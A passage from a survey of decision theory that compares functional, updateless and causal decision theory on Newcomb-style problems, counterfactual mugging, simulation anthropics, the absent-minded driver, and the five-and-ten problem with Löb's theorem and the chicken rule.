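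The two readings coincide if the agent is certain that it would use the same function even if that function had returned something else. Few people know which function describes their decisions, let alone have this certainty. A program with access to its own source code might have it, and so might a decision theorist fully committed to one theory.

The twin prisoner's dilemma is harder for the first reading. If an agent had used a different algorithm, a predictor would have noticed, but the twin might have kept the old one. The supposition applies to the twin only if whatever changed the agent's algorithm would also have changed the twin's. Supposing instead that a particular function had a different output avoids this problem, since the twins share that function by assumption, but that supposition is again a counterpossible.

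For these remaining cases, Kocurek describes several theories. Some philosophers add impossible worlds to the possible ones and rank them all by similarity. Others use causal graphs with extra nodes for mathematical facts, much as Yudkowsky and Soares do. Kocurek favours treating a counterpossible as a change in the meaning of words. For example, one evaluates "If Pluto were a planet, there would be nine planets" by using "planet" in a broader sense, without supposing that anything about Pluto is different. An FDT agent could similarly reinterpret the name of its decision function so that "the function returns two-box" is true, and then check what else is true on that interpretation.

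This also answers the worry about incoherent probabilities. A logician who rejects the principle that every statement is true or false may have less than full confidence in "A or not A", as she uses those words. A theorist describing her can still assign ordinary, coherent probabilities to the ways things might be under her interpretation, and can do the same for an agent supposing something impossible.

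Kocurek concedes that the approach is incomplete because it does not settle which reinterpretations are reasonable. This is a serious gap for FDT, which needs the new interpretation to apply to the predictor's forecast but not to the lesion. The approach permits this interpretation but does not explain why it is the right one. Kocurek suggests that artificial agents might learn suitable graphs by finding out which ones yield the highest payoffs across many typical problems.

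### Accepting a certain loss

Even with a satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals, FDT would recommend some acts that look disastrous. In an example from MacAskill's (2019) *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, an agent must take one of two open boxes. FDT recommends the left one, which contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. The right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. Otherwise she put nothing in it. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she predicted "right". The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

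FDT recommends the left box because, if the agent's algorithm returned "left", it would also have done so in the simulation, and there would be no bomb. CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. MacAskill objects to FDT's recommendation, arguing that an agent certain of each option's outcome should take the best option.

Abram Demski, who works on updateless theories, replied that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents by their average results over everything that could have happened. An agent whose algorithm returns "right" always pays $100, while one that returns "left" pays nothing but burns once in 10²⁴ cases. "Left" does better on average unless burning is worse than losing $10²⁶.

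Another reply to MacAskill is that the verdict depends on what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty left box, it would have taken that box. An agent that sees a bomb can then infer that the predictor made one of her rare errors, and even under UDT it should pay the $100. The alarming verdict arises only if the simulated agent saw a bomb too.

Schwarz gives a less exotic example, in which someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible, and the victim will never be in a similar situation again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz objects that this person is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be.

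A reader of Schwarz's blog argued that an infallible blackmailer would never threaten an FDT agent, so the loss could not happen. With a fallible blackmailer, FDT agents lose less often than CDT agents and still do better on average. Schwarz had a fallible blackmailer in mind and accepts the point about averages. But he would judge a decision theory by how well its followers do in each decision problem, regardless of how they came to face it. On that test, the person who pays $1 does far better. They therefore disagree about whether possibilities the agent now knows did not occur should still count, and Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its answer from neutral premises.

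Critics can explain the appeal of FDT's verdicts without accepting the theory. MacAskill suggests using CDT to evaluate dispositions as well as acts. In the desert, the best disposition is then to be someone who pays the driver, although the act of paying in the city is still a mistake. Schwarz would change the agent's preferences. A proud person who would rather be ruined than give in to blackmail has a good causal reason to refuse, and blackmailers will learn to leave such people alone. Yudkowsky and Soares find it strange that followers of the correct theory of rational choice should have reason to stop using it, as followers of CDT do when acquiring a different disposition would have better effects.

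Schwarz also gives a case in which FDT does not seem to help even on average. Someone is deciding whether to have children, and having them would make the person miserable. They believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, they would probably not exist, and they would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children, and its followers end up more miserable than followers of CDT. The same reader replied that if every generation reasons this way with certainty, the case requires an infinite line of ancestors, because a first ancestor would have had no such reason to have children. Schwarz answered that the father's choice need only be likely to match the child's, and that he could see no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in that version.

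FDT does not win in every environment, since someone could set out to punish its followers. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends on what agents do and not on how they decide. In their example of an unfair problem, a predictor rewards only agents who pick whichever action comes first in the alphabet. Schwarz objects that "depends" is ambiguous. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff depends on the contents of a box, which the agent does not control. FDT comes out ahead only if fairness is defined using the same kind of dependence that FDT uses.

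### Which processes run the same algorithm

Yudkowsky and Soares model subjunctive dependence on calculators that run the same algorithm. MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about which processes run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might work like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly where the ordinary one does not. It is computing something different if the sign means "negative" in that country, but doing the same sum in different notation if the sign means "positive". Nothing in the machines settles which it is doing, so whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm, and hence what FDT recommends, would depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation. On a very permissive interpretation, some part of the US economy might even be running the agent's algorithm, and the agent would then have to imagine the economy changing with its decision.

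A pragmatic version of FDT avoids defining when two processes run the same algorithm. The agent looks for a way to relabel inputs and outputs so that its own decision procedure matches some process in the world. The two calculators match once the minus signs are swapped, whatever the signs mean. The agent uses a match only if it has good evidence for the match and can gain from using it. Otherwise it follows CDT. It can ignore the economy because nobody has found a match there that it could exploit.

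The requirement of evidence is the main constraint here. Relabelling alone is too easy, since a single choice between two acts can be matched with any fact that has two possible values, including whether someone has a lesion. For a software predictor, one could get evidence by giving it many different programs and seeing whether its forecasts follow their outputs. This would be an ordinary causal test across programs, and it would not require supposing that any program returned a different output from the one it did.

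MacAskill's remaining objection is that FDT draws a sharp line where there is none. Suppose that Scottish people tend to one-box and English people to two-box, and a predictor goes by nationality alone. The predictor does not run anything like the agent's algorithm, so FDT apparently recommends two-boxing. Now suppose that some physical condition both causes people to one-box and fills the box. FDT again recommends two-boxing. But if another agent looks at the condition, infers that the person will one-box and fills the box, FDT presumably recommends one-boxing. As this intermediary becomes gradually more sophisticated, a tiny change must at some point switch the recommendation.

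Demski suggested that FDT should accept two-boxing when the predictor does not model the agent. MacAskill replies that FDT then loses much of its motivation, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. This is a fair objection to people who one-box because one-boxers are richer. It is weaker against people who one-box because the prediction depends on their reasoning, since a prediction based on, for example, their nationality does not depend on their reasoning.

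A sudden switch in a theory's recommendation is also not a problem in itself. EDT switches from two-boxing to one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy passes 0.5005. An FDT agent can be unsure whether the predictor modelled it. Suppose it thinks that the predictor modelled it perfectly with probability r, and otherwise filled the box for unrelated reasons. One-boxing raises the chance of a full box by r, which is worth $1,000,000r, and costs $1,000. The recommendation switches at r = 0.001, where the two options are equally good. Assigning a probability does not help an agent that knows exactly how the predictor works and still cannot tell whether the predictor counts as modelling it. That agent needs a principled definition of the boundary. Soares and Levinstein also say that such a definition is missing when the predictor runs an algorithm that is only similar to the agent's.

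### Whether the counterfactuals exist

*Operationalizing FDT* attempts to specify the missing parts of the theory, starting with Parfit's hitchhiker. In a causal graph, everything downstream of an act lies in its future, so the agent cannot have observed it yet. A logical graph is different. The hitchhiker's arrival in the city is downstream of whether its algorithm pays, and the hitchhiker has already observed it. The post therefore distinguishes two questions about an intervention: whether it cuts the arrows leading into the choice, and whether the agent forgets what it has observed downstream. The answers give four possible rules, with these results for the hitchhiker:

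| | Remember what is downstream | Forget what is downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the incoming arrows | Refuses | Pays |
| Keep the incoming arrows | Refuses (this is EDT) | Pays |

Only the rules that forget lead the agent to pay. These rules give different recommendations in a logical version of XOR blackmail, where an agent has found a proof that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money has no logical effect on whether the agent dies. The rule that keeps the incoming arrows recommends burning the $10, and the rule that cuts them does not.

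To draw the graph, the agent starts with an intuitive guess about which logical facts determine which others. It then checks whether its probabilities show the independence the graph implies, and revises the graph until they do. But an agent that already knows the facts gives them probabilities near 0 or 1, which hides any independence between them. To remedy this, the agent could return to an earlier state of its beliefs, perhaps with a logical inductor, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It could also count two facts as linked if their shortest proofs share some structure.

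This is more definite than the original proposal, but it has drawbacks. Different graphs can imply the same pattern of independence, although according to the post, graphs of realistic situations may be detailed enough to rule out most alternatives. The agent must also never update its beliefs about the world on its observations, or it would count the effects of its copies' choices twice. Finally, the procedure still starts from an intuitive guess.

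Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata (2026), argues in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* that no such procedure can succeed, because the counterfactuals that FDT needs do not exist. If a program returns *a* on some input, a standard theory of arithmetic that can describe programs can prove it, since the program's run is a finite calculation. The theory can therefore also prove that the program does not return a different output *b*. Adding the assumption that it does return *b* produces a contradiction, from which every statement follows. To get a useful answer, someone would have to decide which parts of arithmetic to give up, and the program does not determine which.

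Taylor first defends a weaker claim, that finding these counterfactuals is difficult, impossible or not a well-defined problem, and that the difficulty is philosophical as well as technical. She herself thinks the problem, and therefore FDT, is not well defined. Agents that search for proofs about their options face a related difficulty, because they can find misleading proofs about actions they will not take.

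One answer to the objection is Kocurek's first reading, on which an agent that is unsure which algorithm it uses can suppose a different output without contradiction. Another is to use the agent's earlier beliefs, as in *Operationalizing FDT*, because an agent that has not finished computing its output can give several outputs a positive probability. But conditioning on one of those outputs would be a logical form of EDT, and Taylor's argument is explicitly about the 2017 formula, not logical EDT, timeless decision theory or UDT. The objection still seems to stand for a program that knows its own code and already knows its output, until someone explains which mathematical facts remain true when the program supposes a different output.

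Demski's reply to MacAskill suggests a way to avoid the problem in simple cases. When the rules of a one-player game are fully specified, they determine the average payoff of every policy, as the formula for V(π) does in the small version of Newcomb's problem, so an agent can compare policies without supposing anything false about its own algorithm. Someone must still supply the rule that connects the prediction to the policy, and Demski acknowledges that this approach does not cover games with several players or uncertainty about logical facts.

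## Choosing a policy in advance, and the chance of being the simulation

Comparing whole policies, as Demski suggests, is the central idea of updateless decision theory (UDT). Wei Dai introduced the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. In that first version, an agent considers its input (everything it remembers and perceives) and chooses the output for that input that would have the best consequences. Dai found a problem with this in 2010. Suppose two copies of an agent receive the numbers 1 and 2, and each gets $10 if they pick different letters, A or B. Copy 1 cannot tell what choosing A would imply about copy 2's choice, so both may reason alike and choose A. In the revised theory, each copy first picks the best complete rule, such as "A for 1 and B for 2", and then applies it to its own number.

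McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the value of a rule f as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

The sum runs over the possible courses of events E. U(E) is the value of E, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows f. Each rule f is a deterministic policy π, and EU(f) is its value V(π). The agent finds the best rule without using any input, then applies it to the input it has received.

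A UDT agent can still learn from evidence. In one of Dai's examples, an agent must give a probability that each ball drawn from an urn will be red, and it scores better the more probability it gives to the actual colour. The urn starts with five red and five white balls. The best policy to choose in advance is to say 1/2 for the first ball and, if that one is red, 4/9 for the second. An agent that updated on each draw would do the same. Choosing a policy in advance and updating can lead to different choices when the agent's response to one observation affects what happens in situations where it observes something else.

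### Transparent boxes

This happens in *transparent Newcomb*, where the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. Suppose the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full, and that its forecasts are right 99 per cent of the time. There are four deterministic policies:

| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | V(π) |
|---|---|---|
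| One-box | Two-box | $990,010 |
| One-box | One-box | $990,000 |
| Two-box | Two-box | $11,000 |
| Two-box | One-box | $10,010 |

UDT recommends the first policy. An agent following it sees the million, leaves the visible $1,000, and usually ends up much richer than agents who would have taken both boxes. CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes whatever the agent sees.

This is one of Demski's simple cases, so the calculation needs no logical counterfactual. In other cases, the agent must estimate M(f, E) for rules it will not follow. Dai assigned this estimate to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and called how to handle mathematical uncertainty an open problem.

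### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Vladimir Nesov describes a case where an agent that pays gets nothing in return, whereas the one-boxer in transparent Newcomb leaves with a million dollars. An honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor then explains all this and asks for the $100. The agent will never meet the predictor again.

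Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so UDT recommends paying. The predictor need not be very good. If its forecasts are right with probability r, paying is the better policy for any r above 0.505. CDT and EDT agents refuse once the predictor asks, although, as the LessWrong entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out, they would see the value of agreeing if someone consulted them beforehand.

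Nesov rules out two easy reasons to pay. The agent learns of the game only after the toss, so it could not have signed a contract. The coin lands tails in almost every branch of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, so almost no other version of the agent collects the $10,000.

The obvious objection is that the agent knowingly takes a loss, since it knows how the coin landed and that paying benefits no one it cares about. One of Nesov's readers asked why an agent should use its old probabilities when it has better ones. Another gave the usual answer, that someone who wants to be the sort of person who pays had better pay. But the agent wanted to be that sort of person to win a $10,000 prize that it now knows it will not get.

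In a more realistic version from the same discussion, two lottery tickets remain, one of them worth $10,000. While you are out, your friend Bob buys one for you for $100, and it loses. Most people would probably pay Bob back, but other readers pointed out ordinary causal reasons to do so, such as keeping his friendship and encouraging him to do similar favours.

UDT's recommendation also depends on predictors that the agent has not met. Suppose a second predictor gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the first. If the agent will meet the second predictor with probability p and otherwise the first, the expected value of paying is $4,950(1 − p) and that of refusing is $10,000p. Paying is the better policy only if p is below about 0.33. When the first predictor appears, the agent learns that it is not dealing with the second, but a fully updateless agent still uses the original p.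 Defenders of UDT reply that predictors who reward refusal are no more likely than others who reward paying, so their effects roughly cancel. This reply is plausible for exotic predictors, but it makes the theory rely heavily on the agent's initial probabilities.

A symmetric version of the mugging supports the case for paying. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other result. Agents who always pay gain $9,900 on either result, and agents who always refuse gain nothing, so the payer does not have to rely on an average over possibilities that did not happen. But a critic can accept paying in this version and still refuse in Nesov's, where an agent who has seen tails only loses money by paying.

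### Commitment and self-modification

Another defence of UDT is that agents following other theories would choose to become more like UDT agents. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers a CDT agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure. This agent would commit to one-boxing before a predictor examined it, and would likewise commit in advance to paying the mugger. More generally, it would adopt whatever policy it expected, at the time of the rewrite, to have the best causal effects.

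This gives an agent that has already seen tails no reason to pay. loops notes that a CDT agent wouldn't want to become an FDT agent at that point, since the change could only cost it money. The rewrite also protects the agent only from predictors that examine it afterward.

Soares and Fallenstein show this with *retro blackmail*. A researcher has an artificial agent's original source code and could release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million. The agent could stop the virus by paying him $100 million, and he will release it only if he becomes confident that the agent will pay. Before he decides, the agent can rewrite itself to refuse. If it were certain to do so, he could predict this from the original code and would not release the virus. But a CDT agent treats his prediction as independent of what it does now, since he is reasoning about an old copy. It therefore keeps the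 option of paying, and might spend up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite. Choosing a policy by its causal effects does not help, because the policy has no causal effect on the old copy. The agent must also recognise that the copy's reasoning will match its own.

Philosophers also disagree over whether a theory is at fault when its followers would have done better by binding themselves. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads agents to disaster only when they cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this principle has surprising implications for other debates and should be rejected. Someone who accepts the principle can blame the CDT agent's losses on its inability to commit in advance. The argument from self-modification is more persuasive as advice to someone designing an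 agent before it meets any predictors than as an argument that an agent who never made a commitment should pay.

### The chance of being the simulation

A causal decision theorist can also choose to one-box while still updating on observations. Suppose the predictor forecasts the agent's choice by simulating the agent exactly, including what it sees and remembers. The simulated agent then has the same evidence as the real one, so neither can tell which it is. Constructor Theory's *Newcomb's Paradox* makes this argument with an automaton that wants as many puppies as possible. If the automaton knew it was the real one, its simulation would know something different and so would not be perfect.

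If the agent is the simulation, the opaque box has not been filled yet, and one-boxing causes the predictor to put the million in it. If the agent is real, one-boxing loses $1,000. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate the advantage of one-boxing for an agent with credence 1/2 in each possibility:

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

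CDT therefore recommends one-boxing, and would do so even if the agent had a much smaller credence in being the simulation. If that credence is s, one-boxing is better when 1,000,000s exceeds 1,000(1 − s), which is when s is above about 0.001.

This reasoning differs from FDT's. An FDT agent supposes that the forecast and the final act both depend on its output. Here the agent's choice causes only one of them, and the agent does not know which.

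The argument assumes that the predictor runs a simulation, but Newcomb's problem does not require this. If an agent knows that the predictor used only a questionnaire, it knows it is not a simulation run by the predictor, so CDT recommends two-boxing even if the predictor is just as accurate. The argument is therefore little help to someone who thinks one-boxing is right because one-boxers end up richer. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with any forecast that is sure to match its act, on the grounds that only a thing's behaviour or function matters. This seems too permissive, because a forecast written on a slip of paper can also match the act, and few people would think they might be the slip of paper.

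The argument also requires that the agent might be the simulation. A critic can say, "I am conscious and the simulation is not, so I am not the simulation." But an exact, unconscious simulation would go through the same reasoning and choose both boxes, so a conscious agent who reasons this way would be right about being real and still find the opaque box empty. The critic also needs to be very confident that the simulation is not conscious. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure that simulations have no experiences, and would otherwise give itself an even chance of being one. Its credence in being the simulation is then 0.5 per cent, five times what it needs to one-box.

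Finally, the simulated agent must care about the real agent's money. Neal, who recommends one-boxing when the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts, notes that the simulation ends whichever option it picks. If the agent cares only about what happens to itself, it gains nothing by one-boxing as a simulation and loses $1,000 by one-boxing in reality, so it should take both boxes. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* simply assumes that the simulation wants what is best for its real counterpart, and acknowledges that this may be where the theory fails.

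Neal replies that people change from minute to minute, so refusing to care about the real agent would imply not caring about one's own future self. The comparison is imperfect, because the simulation does not become the real agent. But if an agent has even odds of being simulated, a little concern for the real agent is enough to make one-boxing better. The simulation only has to value the real agent's money more than a thousandth as much as it would value its own.

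A selfish agent would also want its copies to care about each other if it could arrange this before being copied. Suppose one copy will choose between one scoop of ice cream for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, the agent doesn't know which copy it will be, so it prefers that the other copy get two scoops, but a selfish copy making the choice afterwards would take the one scoop for itself.

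### How likely the agent is to be simulated

The agent's exact credence that it is the simulation matters when the predictor is less accurate. Cooper and colleagues model a predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time. It tosses a coin, then simulates the agent on tails or fills the box at random on heads. "Halfers" keep a credence of 1/2 in tails because the agent was going to face the boxes either way. They split that credence equally between being the simulation and being the real agent, so the chance of being the simulation is 1/4. "Thirders" count three positions the agent might be in, one on heads and two on tails, and give each a credence of 1/3.

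With a million at stake, both credences favour one-boxing. They give different results in the small version of the problem, where the boxes are worth 5 and 10. Against a 75 per cent predictor, always one-boxing and always two-boxing both average 7.5. The thirder is also indifferent, since 1/3 × 10 equals 2/3 × 5, but the halfer prefers two-boxing by 3/4 × 5 − 1/4 × 10 = 1.25. If the predictor's accuracy is between 0.75 and about 0.83, a halfer who follows CDT two-boxes even though always one-boxing earns more on average.

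Jessica Taylor showed in 2016 that the thirder's agreement with the best policy holds generally in *memoryless environments*. These environments move through a series of states, and the expected number of steps is finite. In each state, the agent acts only on its current observation. Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging both fit this description if the predictor runs a copy of the agent.

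The thirder's rule is a case of the *self-indication assumption* (SIA). Write N(s) for the expected number of times that an agent following policy π will be in state s. An agent that observes o should then have this credence in being in s:

P(s | o, π) = N(s) / Σ N(s′)

where the sum covers every state s′ in which the agent would observe o. A standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake someone once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. When she wakes, SIA gives heads a credence of 1/3. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) contrasts this rule, under the name generalised thirding, with generalised double halving, which gives 1/2.

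Taylor proved that a CDT agent with SIA credences can follow any optimal UDT policy without wanting to deviate. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging the predictor asks the real agent for $100 on tails and asks a simulation of the agent on heads. An agent that is asked has credence 1/2 in being the simulation, so under CDT paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Before the toss, the policy of paying has the same expected value.

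### The absent-minded driver

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had proved an equivalent result in 1997, in the paper that introduced the absent-minded driver. A driver going home at night passes two identical exits and cannot remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his policy is worth

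V = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Suppose he has adopted this policy and is at an exit. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two thirds of them, so SIA gives a credence of 0.6 to being at the first and 0.4 to being at the second. Leaving is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues from the first exit, he will follow his policy at the second, which is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. Continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to change his policy.

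The credences must suit the decision theory. If the driver kept the SIA credences but supposed that a new p would apply at both exits, as an EDT agent might, he would count the second exit twice, once in his credences and again in the effects of his choice. He would then choose p = 1/3, which yields only 1 on average. EDT can agree with the best policy in this kind of problem if it uses double-halving credences.

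CDT and SIA fit together because SIA weights states by how often the agent visits them, and the same weights determine how a small change in policy affects V. If the agent takes an action slightly more often after a given observation, the change in V is approximately the sum, over the states with that observation, of how often the agent visits each state times the gain from the extra use of the action there. CDT with SIA therefore favours an action exactly when taking it slightly more often would raise V. At the best policy, no small change raises V, so an agent using CDT and SIA has no reason to depart from it.

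The converse fails because a policy that no small change would improve may still not be the best. If the driver's payoffs are instead 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving past both, his best policy is always to continue, which earns 2. But if he expects always to leave, he knows that he is at the first exit. Continuing would take him to the second, where he expects to leave and get 0, so he leaves now and gets 1. Continuing with probability 1/4 also passes CDT's test, although its average payoff of 0.875 is the lowest of any policy. UDT avoids these policies because it compares complete policies, while CDT changes one act and assumes that the others stay the same.

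A predictor can create the same trap. Suppose a mugger flips a coin. On tails, he asks the agent for $101. On heads, he runs two simulations of the agent being asked and pays the agent $100 if both agree to pay. Always paying loses $0.50 on average. But a CDT agent that expects to pay has credence 2/3 in being one of the simulations, where refusing would forfeit $100, so it values paying at 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33 more than refusing. Such failures do not depend on uncertainty about the right credences. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) describes a game with three awakenings and no coin tosses, in which the credences are uncontroversial but the causally best choices on each awakening add up to a worse result.

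Cooper and colleagues extend the result to problems without exact copies. In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who decides twice without remembering the first time and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would behave the same way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and otherwise did the opposite. On this model, Dorothea has a 6/7 chance of being a simulation. CDT then permits her to cooperate with probability 0, about 0.36 or about 0.88. The last is the best policy and 0.36 is the worst.

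The number of simulations in such a model is arbitrary. Theodora could run extra simulations and ignore them, which would change Dorothea's credence but not the policies that CDT permits. The 6/7 is therefore hard to read as a belief about where Dorothea really is.

The method also requires the other parties' behaviour to change continuously with the agent's policy. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems without this continuity, no reasonable assignment of credences lets a CDT agent follow the best policy. Their guarantees therefore do not cover Nozick's rule, under which the predictor leaves the box empty if the agent randomises at all. They also assume that the agent and its copies make their random choices independently, so their results do not cover a predictor that knows the agent's random seed.

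## Why an action that is never taken has no reliable value

An agent can misjudge its options even when nobody is predicting it. In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It knows its own source code and that of its environment. It should take the $10, but Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* that some reasonable-looking agents take the $5 because they can prove that if they take the $10, they get nothing.

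This is possible because of what "if" means in formal logic. "If A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so when A is false the whole statement is true, whether or not B is true. An agent that can prove it will not take the $10 can also prove both "if I take the $10, I get nothing" and "if I take the $10, I get a million dollars", so neither statement is a guide to what the $10 is worth.

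### How a proof-searching agent takes the $5

A *proof-based agent* chooses by searching for proofs about the consequences of its actions. The proofs are in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also describe computer programs. Demski and Garrabrant's agent follows this rule:

1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y".
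2. If the search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

The environment pays the agent whatever it takes. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". Suppose P is provable. Given enough time, the agent's search finds a proof, and the agent takes the $5. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10 and the "if" part is therefore false. So if P is provable, P is true. The formal system can prove this implication, because it can describe the agent's code.

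*Löb's theorem*, published in 1955, completes the argument that P is provable. It states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

The theorem is surprising because anyone who trusts a formal system would accept "if P is provable, then P is true" for every P, but the system itself can prove this only for statements that it can prove anyway. The proof uses a sentence S that amounts to "if S is provable, then P is true". If S is provable, the system can also prove that S is provable, and combining this with S gives a proof of P. By the theorem's assumption, P is then true. So if S is provable, P is true, which is what S states. This reasoning is therefore a proof of S, and a proof of S leads to a proof of P.

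*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that Löb's theorem makes several standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent once they include self-referential sentences. It presents two alternative logics that avoid the theorem.

The agent's proof is valid, and P is true. The agent's mistake is using P to measure what the $10 note is worth. More thinking does not correct this, because the agent makes P true by acting on it.

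*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the argument confuses "P is provable" with "this particular search finds a proof of P". Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, identifies when we can infer the second from the first. In that version, the agent looks for the payoff of each action separately, and it must know something about the order of its own search. For example, it must know that it would find a proof of "if I take the $10, I get $0" before a proof of any other payoff for the $10. Without this kind of asymmetry, the same argument would also prove that the agent takes the $10, which is a contradiction. Demski and Garrabrant's agent has the asymmetry in its rule, because finding a proof can only lead it to take the $5.

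An agent could instead look for any proof about which note is better, starting with the shortest. It would take the $10 here, because the environment is so simple that the proof that the $10 is better is very short. But misleading proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer when the environment becomes more complicated. If a programmer rewrote the environment to be harder to analyse but pay the same amounts, the agent could find a misleading proof first.

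Misleading proofs can also make an algorithm misjudge another program's actions. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein) describes a program that always outputs "Low" and earns 1, though "Med" would earn 2 and "High" 3. A proof-based algorithm looks for the program's best action by checking which action provably earns 3, and it happens to check "Med" first. Because the program provably never outputs "Med", the algorithm can prove "if it outputs Med, it earns 3", so it recommends "Med".

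Löb's theorem does not always harm proof-based agents. *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) describes a program for the prisoner's dilemma that searches simultaneously for a proof that it should cooperate and a proof that it should defect. The theorem helps show that this program cooperates with a copy of itself, although it defects against a program that always defects.

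### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed a way to block the misleading proofs, and Slepnev (2011) published a proof that it works in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The oracle is an imaginary device that tells the agent whether any given statement is provable, so the agent needs no time limit on its search. The agent follows three steps:

1. If it is provable that the agent does not take some action, take that action immediately.
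2. Otherwise, find a payoff for each action that provably follows from taking it.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Step 1 is the *chicken rule*. Suppose that "if I take the $10, I get $0" were provable. The environment's code also gives a proof of "if I take the $10, I get $10". The agent cannot get both amounts, so it would be provable that the agent does not take the $10. By the chicken rule, the agent would then take the $10, and the formal system would have proved something false. A *sound* system proves only true statements, so it contains no proof of the misleading statement, and the agent finds the correct payoffs and takes the $10. Step 1 is never triggered in a sound system, because any proof that triggered it would be a proof of something false.

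In Slepnev's own example, Newcomb's problem, the environment is a program that runs the agent's code once to fill the opaque box and again to calculate the payment. From this program alone, the system can prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000, so the agent one-boxes.

The threat can also be implicit in the order of the search. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm checks the highest payoff first. When it chooses for itself, a proof that it never takes some action would also yield a proof that this action earns the highest payoff. The algorithm would then choose that action, or another one that provably earns as much. Benson-Tilsen studies simple agents that use the first payoff they can prove for each action, and proves that only this kind of search guarantees the best result. The search for each action must start with a payoff at least as high as any possible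 one.

Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfactory, because the agent deliberately limits its knowledge of itself and might delete the rule if it could rewrite its code. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* thinks an agent might see why it needs the rule. The choice resembles transparent Newcomb, because what the agent would do on seeing a proof about its own action affects how well it can reason when it sees no such proof. The agent also cannot prove within its own system that the threat is empty, because that would require proving that the system is sound.

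The rule is harder to apply to an agent that reasons with probabilities. The closest equivalent is to take any action to which the agent assigns probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that, in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this version of the rule may make the action's probability only infinitesimal.

### When only a fault would lead to the action

Taking the $10 has no defined expected payoff for an EDT agent that is certain not to take it, just as one-boxing has none for an agent that is certain to two-box. A real agent may never be quite certain what it will do, since its hardware could fail, but then the probabilities conditional on taking the $10 describe what happens when the hardware fails.

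Suppose an agent choosing between $5 and $10 takes the $5 unless a cosmic ray hits its circuits, and a hit also causes $100 of damage. The agent takes the $10 only when a ray has hit it, so EDT values taking the $10 at −$90 and taking the $5 at $5. The agent therefore takes the $5, and taking the $10 remains correlated with damage. Demski and Garrabrant give a similar example of an agent that always takes the left path because it would go right only if it were damaged. The agent's conditional expectation for going right may be accurate, but it measures the harm done by the cosmic ray, not the value of the right-hand path.

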